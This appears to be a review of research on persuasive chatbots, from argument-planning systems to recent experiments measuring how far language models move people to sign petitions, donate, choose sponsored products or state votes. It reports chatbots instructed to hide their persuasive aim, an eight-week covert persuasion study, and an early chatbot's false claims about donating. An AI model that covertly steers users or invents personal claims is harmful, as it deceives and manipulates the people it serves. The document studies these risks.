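The dialogues changed few minds. In the first, only two participants switched between believing and disbelieving the opening claim, one in each direction. In the second, the last speaker says that manufacturers removed a mercury-based preservative from the children's vaccine more than 15 years ago. Some participants took this reassurance as an admission that the preservative had been dangerous. A persuader who relied on the intended diagram would have expected the statement to help.

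Researchers can also test argumentation theory by looking at which arguments people choose. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, analysed more than 130 discussions and 140 questionnaires. In one task, as Polberg and Hunter describe it, participants read two speakers' positions and chose which of four arguments they would use next. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that the theory predicted such choices poorly, while their own prediction model reached 76% accuracy.

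This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because people don't use every argument they accept. Someone who thinks cycling is healthy may not mention it because it is obvious. Polberg and Hunter add that the researchers or their annotators drew the diagrams, and that later methods have replaced the version of the theory they tested. The result still matters to anyone building a persuasive program, because the program has to predict what B will say next as well as what B will accept.

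### Language models as judges of arguments

A chatbot that persuades people needs some ability to tell which arguments remain strong after several replies. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested this by giving language models the arguments from a debate in order, without showing which ones attacked or supported others, and asking the models to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They compared the rankings with scores from QuAD, a formal method in which attacks lower an argument's score and supporting arguments raise it.

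In the study, every argument started at 0.5. When an argument has a single attacker and no support, QuAD multiplies its starting score by 1 minus the attacker's score. In the cycling chain, the fitness argument alone scores 0.5. Once the danger argument attacks it, it scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. When the path argument attacks the danger argument, danger drops to 0.25 and fitness rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Dung's theory doesn't produce this kind of partial recovery, which also appeared in Rahwan and colleagues' experiment.

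Sanayei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. They measured agreement with QuAD as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On 19 short debates from the website DebatePedia, the average was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 when the instructions included three worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step. On arguments from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, the same change raised the average from 0.11 to 0.35. The models generally did better on the act with 11 arguments than on those with 33 and 39.

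All four models date from 2024, so these figures probably don't reflect what current language models can do. In the comparison with QuAD, every argument starts at 0.5, so the scores depend only on the arrows and not on whether an argument is plausible. A model can therefore lose marks for ranking a true statement above a false one. QuAD also can't handle arguments that attack each other in a circle, which excludes the direct conflict between fitness and danger.

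A designer who doesn't want to rely on the model's own ranking can have the model list the arguments and the attacks between them, then have an ordinary program calculate the ranking. Sanayei and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Freedman and others that works in a similar way. The calculation is then easy to check, but the result still depends on whether the model identifies the same attacks as the listener would. In the flu dialogues, people reading the same words often disagreed about which arguments attacked which.

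## Did systems that planned their arguments change what people did?

A program that can rank arguments still has to choose which one to use now and which to keep for later. Before large language models, several researchers built chatbots that planned this choice in advance or matched each reply to what the user cared about. Language models have since replaced these systems, but the trials of the older chatbots are still worth reading because the researchers compared carefully chosen arguments with random ones, which Koit and Õim never did.

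The chatbots changed some people's stated opinions and intentions. In the one trial that observed an action, a donation to charity, humans did the persuading.

### A search through possible conversations

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, describe a chatbot that argued about UK tuition fees, then £9,000 a year at most universities. They wrote 146 arguments, drawing on newspaper articles and online forums, and recorded which ones countered which. The chatbot took the opposite side from the user on whether to abolish the fees. Users replied by ticking counterarguments on a menu, which included an option to disagree for another reason.

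The chatbot's partner model represented how far the user was likely to believe each argument and which concerns mattered to them. Hadoux and colleagues illustrate the difference between beliefs and concerns with a hospital fundraiser who stops a passing professor. The professor may believe that the hospital funds cancer research and buys hearing equipment, but care more about the research.

Most of this information came from people other than the user. Eighty survey participants rated each argument, which gave the program a spread of possible beliefs instead of a single estimate. Another 110 people ranked concerns such as education, fairness and government finances, and answered questions about their age, children and personality. The researchers used these answers to train a classifier for each pair of concerns, predicting which one a new user would rank higher, though 110 people is a small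 sample for that many classifiers.

Suppose the chatbot is defending the fees and the user ticks the objection that students end up in debt. The chatbot can reply either that a degree is an investment in a career or that abolishing fees would raise taxes for people who never went to university. To choose, it simulates the rest of the conversation many times using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped AlphaGo play the board game Go. Each simulation has four steps.

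1. The program picks a reply, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations but also trying some it has rarely used.
2. It guesses the user's response. For each available counterargument it draws a belief from the survey data, and keeps the counterargument if that belief is above 0.5. It ranks the ones it has kept and drops a random number from the bottom, because people don't voice every objection they have.
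3. It continues in the same way, taking both sides in turn, until the conversation ends.
4. It scores the finished conversation and credits the score to the replies that led there.

After 1,000 simulations the program sends the reply with the best score. Users waited between half a second and five seconds.

The score is the product of two numbers. One is the concern score, which is 1 minus the average share of people who care more about a concern the program left out than about the one it used. If 70% of people like this user rank employment above government finances, the career answer gets a concern score of 0.7 and the tax answer gets 0.3.

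The other number is the user's predicted belief in the chatbot's goal at the end. Suppose this belief starts at 0.2 and the user's belief in the debt objection is 0.6. The objection lowers belief in the goal to 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. If the user's belief in the career answer is 0.7, that answer lowers belief in the objection to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18, and belief in the goal rises to 0.08 + (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.83. If the chatbot gives the tax answer instead, and the user's belief in it is 0.9, belief in the goal rises to 0.94.

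If the conversation ends there in both cases, the career answer scores 0.7 × 0.83 = 0.58 and the tax answer 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28. The program sends the career answer, even though it predicts that the tax answer would leave the user more convinced.

The belief rule is extremely optimistic, since one answered objection takes this user from clear disbelief, at 0.2, to strong belief, at 0.83. Hadoux and colleagues wanted an argument to recover only part of the belief it had lost, as it did in Rahwan and colleagues' experiment in Dubai, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. In their worked example, they let the answered objection regain some strength, which the definition rules out. Even with that change, this user would end at 0.61 and so still come to believe the goal.

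The search also depends on how well the program simulates the user. A prediction model like Rosenfeld and Kraus's could help, but they built theirs for an agent that suggests arguments to people in a discussion, so its accuracy measures prediction, not persuasion. They later designed an agent to persuade people. Hadoux and colleagues list it among the systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to a good outcome.

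### The tuition-fee trials

Hadoux and colleagues recruited 261 British adults online and analysed data from 245 of them. Of these, 126 talked to the planning chatbot, and the other 119 talked to a chatbot that had the same arguments and menu but chose its replies at random. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their view on a slider from −3 (against abolishing the fees) to 3 (for abolishing them).

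The average change was 0.16 points with the planning chatbot and 0.14 with the random one, on a scale six points wide. The change was statistically significant only for the planning chatbot, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude from this that planning works better. This doesn't follow, because the two averages are almost the same and they never tested whether the difference between them was significant. The preprint's abstract calls the planning system "superior" to the random one, while the abstract of the journal version of *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* says only that the study compares them.

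The random chatbot left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of its conversations, compared with 2% for the planning chatbot. Any small advantage of the planning chatbot could therefore come from answering people more fully rather than from planning.

A simpler method did much better in a trial on the same topic. The chatbot in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (Chalaguine and Hunter, 2020) let users type freely. It matched the user's sentence to the closest of 1,288 collected arguments, then looked for a counterargument that addressed the same concern, such as student debt or fairness. It did not plan any further ahead. If it found no counterargument, it used one of seven stock arguments for keeping the fees. Fifty people talked to this chatbot, and another 50 talked to a version that picked counterarguments at random. Both groups rated their agreement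 with keeping the fees on a five-step scale before and after the chat.

| Chatbot | People | Moved toward its goal | No change | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoux and colleagues: planned | 126 | 51.6% | 7.1% | 41.3% |
| Hadoux and colleagues: random | 119 | 48.7% | 14.3% | 37.0% |
| Chalaguine and Hunter: matched to concerns | 50 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Chalaguine and Hunter: random | 50 | 8% | 82% | 10% |

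The two trials used different scales, which explains part of the contrast. A slider that moves in steps of 0.01 records a change whenever someone doesn't set it to exactly the same position again, so many of the changes in the first two rows may not reflect a change of opinion. Moving from "disagree" to "neutral" on the other trial's scale is more likely to be deliberate.

The difference between Chalaguine and Hunter's two chatbots is surprisingly large, at 38 percentage points (pp). The chatbot gave an average of 12 arguments per conversation, seven of which were stock arguments that both versions shared. If the chatbots caused the whole difference, it would have to come from the other five arguments. Part of it may instead come from differences between the participants. Chalaguine and Hunter used the conversations with the random chatbot to train the other one, so the two groups apparently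 took part one after the other and were not randomly assigned.

Two other studies also support matching arguments to people's concerns. In an earlier study with 100 participants, Hadoux and Hunter found that doing so made a dialogue more persuasive than choosing arguments at random. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019) describes a chatbot that argued for eating less meat without understanding anything the user wrote. Chalaguine and Hunter report that it was more likely to change people's attitudes when it took their concerns into account. The evidence for matching arguments to concerns is therefore better than the evidence for planning several moves ahead.

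Tuition fees are also an odd topic for testing whether a chatbot can move people to act. Ordinary participants can't abolish them, so the chatbot can only change their opinions. Hadoux and colleagues accept that even intending to do something differs from doing it, and say they measured beliefs partly because these are easier to measure in online surveys.

### Vaccines and stated intentions

In 2021, Chalaguine and others built a chatbot for people who did not want a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the programme of PyConDE & PyData Berlin (2024), a conference for programmers, the chatbot answered users' typed objections from a small store of arguments. Chalaguine (2024), in *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?*, reports a positive change in stance of 20%, apparently meaning that a fifth of the participants became more favourable. Attributing this change to the chatbot would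 require a control group, and the figure does not measure how many people got vaccinated.

In 2021, Altay and colleagues found that five minutes with a chatbot improved French participants' attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination and increased their intention to get vaccinated. Brand and Stafford (2022) replicated the effect using a branching dialogue with vaccine-hesitant people in the UK. But participants reported these intentions in surveys and may not have acted on them.

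### Donations that people promised and donations they made

A study in which both sides were human shows how far apart promises and actions can be. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to try to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, both people privately entered an amount to donate. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations.

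The researchers labelled every sentence in 300 of these conversations. They call their ten categories "strategies", though each is a single technique.

| Technique | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | A donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotional appeal | Syrian children live with daily violence | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | The charity is highly rated | 779 |
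| Foot-in-the-door | Asking for a small gift before a larger one | 134 |
| Self-modelling | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Replacing birthday presents with donations | 91 |
| Donation information | The money comes out of the task payment | 362 |
| Question about the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Question about the task | Whether the person would like to know more | 180 |
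| Personal question | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |

The persuaders' other 1,737 sentences were greetings, direct requests and the like.

Of the people being persuaded, 545 (54%) donated, but Wang and colleagues had no control group. The persuaders give some indication of how many would have donated anyway, since 424 of them (42%) donated although nobody was assigned to persuade them. However, they had just spent at least ten turns arguing for the charity, and some had promised to donate to set an example. The gap of 12 percentage points therefore does not measure the effect of persuasion on donations.

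In the labelled conversations, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised, while seven gave more. A study that measured only what people agreed to in the conversation would have counted all 236 as successes, although only 148 donated.

Only one technique, donation information, had a statistically significant link with donating across all participants. Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions make it easier to give, but also that people who already meant to give may have asked how to do it. The other techniques may work only on some people. Emotional appeals, for example, were associated with more donations among extraverted people. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such patterns in a small sample. With so many possible combinations of ten techniques and many personality scores, a few links would also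 appear by chance.

### What held these systems back

Each chatbot could discuss only the topic for which someone had collected arguments. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, a survey from 2024, classifies the persuasive ones as "retrieval-based", meaning they looked up stored replies. The ones it lists cover meat, tuition fees, COVID-19 vaccines and city cycling. *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018) proposed to automate some of the collecting with a simple chatbot that asks people generic questions and records the arguments they give.

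Even a large collection of arguments had gaps. In 15% of the planning chatbot's conversations, the user disagreed at some point for a reason that wasn't on the menu, and the program couldn't respond to that reason because it never received it. Letting users type freely solved this only in part. Of the 50 people who talked to Chalaguine and Hunter's concern-matching chatbot, 15 felt that it understood them throughout, and only ten felt that it had addressed all their points.

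Language models removed the need for menus and stored replies but didn't immediately make chatbots persuasive. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) includes a conversation with a baseline system built on BART, an early language model. The chatbot wrote that it was going to donate some of its money and had a great story about helping a child. Human persuaders had also used self-modelling and personal stories, but the chatbot's claims were false, since it had no money and had never helped a child. When it finally asked for a donation, the user answered "Maybe" and the chatbot wished them a great day.

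*Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (2023) used InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, to seek donations for the same charity. In one published conversation, the chatbot answered all of the user's questions and kept them fairly engaged, but the user disagreed that it was persuasive or had made them more likely to donate.

Several ideas from this period have outlasted the software. Wang and colleagues' labels are an early version of today's prompted techniques. Researchers still build systems that plan, but without a hand-drawn map of arguments. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024), a paper on planning conversations that a system leads, still uses the PersuasionForGood dialogues. Chalaguine's 2024 talk used the old vaccine chatbot, with its small store of arguments, as a baseline for ChatGPT.

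## How far can current chatbots move people to act?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot made people considerably more likely to sign a petition and to give part of a small bonus to charity. Unlike trials of older chatbots, these experiments recorded actions and compared them with a control group. But the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, and trials outside paid studies suggest that few people would do so otherwise.

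### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each experiment used eight real petitions, with ten used across the two, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a petition and a conversation. Most participants talked to a leading language model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The control group, about a fifth of the total, talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations took seven minutes on average.

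Afterwards, anyone willing to sign the petition could open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it and click a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed every step. This matters because people often promise more than they do, as many did in Wang and colleagues' study of donations.

The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed each action compared with the control group.

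| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Share of the participant's own bonus given to the organisation | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Choosing the organisation over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Clicks in a fundraising task, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects in the first row amount to about 13 extra signatures per 100 conversations in the first experiment and about 20 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, two new petitions and several prompted techniques designed to get people to act. The new techniques explain only part of the increase, because the effect of a prompt used in both experiments also rose, from about 12 to 16.2 percentage points.

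The effects on giving were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8p. In the clicking task, each click earned the organisation 3p, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. The effect on clicking is no longer statistically significant if one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can get people to sign a petition, but weak evidence that it can get them to make an effort for the cause.

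People in the control group had the same opportunity to sign, so the effect can't come from the invitation alone. But they had talked about an unrelated topic while the others talked about the petition, so some of the effect may come from learning about the cause. A third group that read a neutral description of the petition would have shown how much.

The conversations changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the petition, and attitudes mostly among people who didn't. Someone who already wants more protection for trees has little room to become more supportive, but may never have signed anything about it. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain more from talking to sympathisers than from trying to convert opponents.

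Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing. Their chatbots had effects similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments varied widely.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Comparing chatbots with humans directly requires both to make the same case to similar people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an early study of this kind, found that a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet arguing in favour of immigration had an effect indistinguishable from that of the human comparison.

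Later models did better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders came from five groups.

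| Human persuaders | Preparation | Attitude effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |

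The AI had a larger effect than every group. Its lead ranged from 4.1 points over the coached debaters to 8.2 over the members of the public, and disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages sent at human typing speed.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best results. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get people to donate to the same charity. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a conversation that typically took ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

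The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, compared with a control group that had talked about something non-political. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people. The direct comparison between the AI and the canvassers is firmer because it doesn't depend on the control group. People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 points more on average than those who talked to canvassers, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

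The AI raised more than the canvassers both because the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher and because those who donated gave 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus.

The AI's effect here is also much larger than the 4.9 percentage points in the petition experiment. One likely reason is that the chatbots in that experiment argued for a signature and the request for money came afterwards, whereas in the later experiment the donation was the goal of the conversation.

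Canvassers usually meet people in person, where they can use their voice and see how someone reacts. In this experiment they had to type to strangers, and the platform blocked copying and pasting, so they couldn't use prepared answers. The AI was better at fundraising by text chat, but the experiment didn't test how the same canvassers would have compared on a doorstep.

### How long the effects last

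In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

About 4.5 months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 percentage points (pp), with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so any remaining lead was much smaller than the original 14.7 pp.

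This fading may not matter for a single action, such as a first donation or a petition signature, which still counts after the effect fades. It matters more to a charity that wants monthly donors, or to a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an election in autumn.

The follow-up also bears on whether participants were just trying to please the researchers. Anyone who has spent ten minutes hearing about a charity can guess what the researchers hope they will do next. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please is a hard way to explain an effect lasting for months. That is a reasonable defence of the attitude results, but not of the donation results, because the effect on donations didn't last. The comparison with canvassers is a better defence of those, since people who spoke to canvassers could make the same guess, yet gave much less than people who spoke to the AI.

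### Choosing a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

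| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| A search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| A chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| A chatbot argued for them | 61.2% |
| A chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A chatbot argued for them while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

The chatbots in the second and third rows used the same layout, so the 34.4 pp difference between them is the effect of the arguments. With the warning and labels, the figure dropped by only 5.7 pp, which was not statistically significant. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the chatbot in the third row reported noticing any bias.

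This effect is larger than the effect on petitions, but the task was easier. Participants were going to choose a free book anyway, and the chatbot influenced only which one. When the researchers then offered $1 in place of the book, most people took the money, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the five versions of the shop.

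Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. People who had been steered did seem to value their choice about as much as the others did. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so the experiment is weak evidence about purchases that people care about. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions with a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points for the search page.

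### Saying how one will vote

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day. They knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to a press release about the study (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

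The chatbots changed the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate by 2 to 3 percentage points (pp) in the United States, 8 to 10 pp in Canada and 6 to 9 pp in Poland. These figures compare people who heard arguments for a candidate with people who heard arguments for the opponent, so they combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. In the United States, for example, the difference in support for Kamala Harris was 3.1 pp, while support among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rose by 2.1 pp during the conversation. A campaign whose opponent had no chatbot should expect an effect closer to 2.1 pp.

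In the American experiment, people also rated how likely they were to vote at all. A chatbot that favoured a person's own candidate raised this rating by about two points out of 100 compared with one that favoured the opponent. There was little room for a larger increase, because at least half of Donald Trump's supporters had already answered 100. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots won over some opponents and mobilised some supporters, much like the chatbots in the petition experiments. The evidence for mobilisation was weaker elsewhere. In Canada, for instance, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote.

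All of these are answers to survey questions. Someone who names a candidate after a conversation may change their mind or stay at home on election day.

### Outside paid studies

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in online research and were paid for their attention. At the roughly £12 an hour paid in the donation experiment, ten minutes of someone's time cost £2, while the AI's arguments raised about 21p. The actions were also easy. A signature took a minute, and the donation came from money that the participant had only just been given. Nobody had to spend their savings, change their diet or get a vaccination.

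Online shops can test chatbots on real customers spending their own money. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report field experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. In one, some customers could ask a chatbot questions before buying, while the control group had no live help. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. More people bought something, but the average basket stayed about the same size. Across the retailer's experiments with AI, product returns did not increase and customer ratings did not fall.

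Part of this gain comes from ordinary customer service. If someone buys a coat after a chatbot tells them it comes in their size, the chatbot has given them a fact they wanted. Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of such information from the effect of persuasion. One of them was also an employee of the retailer, and two were consultants to it.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a more recent trial of a chatbot built to sell, covering 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the chatbot than without one. On 20 of the sites, the trial also compared the chatbot with the site's own chat staff. Among chat users, 11.26% of those who talked to the chatbot and 11.20% of those who talked to staff went on to make a purchase, a booking or a serious enquiry. The company that sells the chatbot ran the trial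 and had an interest in a good result, but the only advantage it found over staff was that a conversation with the chatbot cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. The large lead over canvassers in the donation experiment may therefore not carry over to other kinds of persuasion.

The political study closest to everyday chatbot use measured only attitudes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject.

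Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion produced a change of 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation produced a change of 21 points.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and later added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people who heard the chatbot's arguments because they were in the hidden-persuasion group, the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.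 A passing mention in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

### Why reaching people may matter more than skill

A chatbot's total effect depends on how many people talk to it and how much more likely each conversation makes them to act. Suppose a campaign messages a million people, 1% of them start talking to its chatbot, and the conversation raises petition signing by 20 percentage points. The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2,000 signatures. A better technique might increase the effect to 24 points, for a total of 2,400. With the original technique, but with 5% of recipients talking to the chatbot, the total would be 10,000.

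A gain of 4 pp is a realistic allowance for skill, since the prompted techniques in the second petition experiment had effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 pp. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. David Rand, a researcher on the voting experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it.

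One real campaign gives some idea of how often people reply to a chatbot. Before a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an automated assistant text undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied. Nobody measured the effect on votes. If every reply had led to a full conversation that worked as well as the best ones in Canada, the assistant would have gained about 1,000 votes. That could decide a very close race, but Taylor won easily.

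Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, gives a higher estimate in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. It says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. The company's totals for the year are lower, at 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, or about one per 100. The two sets of figures are compatible if most people received several messages.

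The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical, since someone who answers a political text probably cares about politics already. The petition experiments suggest that those who support the cause are the easiest to move to action, but they may also be the most likely to act without a chatbot.

With cheap chatbots, reach is no longer limited by the number of people available to do the persuading. A canvasser can hold only a few conversations an hour, while a chatbot can talk to everyone who replies. This helps most where people already want to talk. For example, a shop's customers arrive with questions about what to buy, so a chatbot can influence a decision they are about to make without first having to get their attention.

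## Which techniques produce action, and does combining them help?

In March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight techniques for getting people to sign a petition. For each technique, they added a different instruction to the basic one that every persuading chatbot received. About 1,000 people talked to a chatbot using each technique, and about 2,000 were in the control group.

| Technique | What the model had to do | Effect on signing |
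|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Use any, all or none of the techniques below | +23.7 pp |
| Planning | Help the person settle when, where and how they will act | +21.2 pp |
| Small commitments | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of an injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
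| Regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Impact facts | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Issue facts | Give new facts and expert findings about the problem itself | +16.2 pp |

The overall effect of 19.7 pp implies that the four techniques in the middle of the table averaged about 19 pp.

All eight techniques worked, and the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.002). Their exact order is much less certain because, with 1,000 people per technique, random variation could shift the gap between any two by up to about 4 percentage points in either direction. Free choice therefore clearly beat issue facts, but its 2.5-point lead over planning could be due to chance.

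The techniques had similar effects even though the models followed their instructions. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each of the seven responses the single techniques were meant to produce, such as making a plan or feeling regret. Each single technique generally scored highest on the response it targeted, and free choice scored high on nearly all seven.

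Other parts of a prompt may matter more than the technique. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling the chatbot to hide its aim cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points. The best and worst petition techniques differ by only 7.5 points, though the two tasks are so different that this comparison is rough. The petition experiments can't show the effect of hiding the aim, because every persuading chatbot had to hide it.

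### Letting the model choose

In Koit and Õim's model, a strategy chooses among tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues' free-choice prompt, "Mega", is a partial test of whether such a choice helps. An operator who already knew that planning was the best single technique would gain 2.5 percentage points by switching to free choice, or 25 extra signatures per 1,000 conversations. An operator who would otherwise pick one of the seven techniques at random would gain about 4.6 points.

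This is only a partial test of whether choosing the right technique helps, because the prompt also lets the model mix techniques. The gain could come from using several techniques in one conversation, even if the model chose them badly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a chatbot that switches between techniques at random.

The prompt also leaves out much of what a strategy does in Koit and Õim's model, such as determining when to give up. The free-choice prompt leaves the response to a refusal up to the language model, and the experiment didn't compare different rules for handling refusals.

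### Facts and attitudes

Issue facts came last, which is surprising because a similar prompt had changed attitudes the most in earlier work. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues using one of eight prompts. The facts prompt, reprinted in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), instructs the model to act as a canvasser, lead with evidence the user is unlikely to know, cite studies, correct misconceptions, and build a logical case rather than appeal to emotion.

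The table gives the results of the third experiment, with attitudes measured in points out of 100.

| Technique | Attitude effect compared with the basic prompt | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Style of a parliamentary debate | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic prompt: be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.8 | 6.9 |
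| Showing that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Appealing to the listener's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Listening at length before arguing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, the facts prompt changed attitudes by 10.6 points and the basic prompt by 8.3. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

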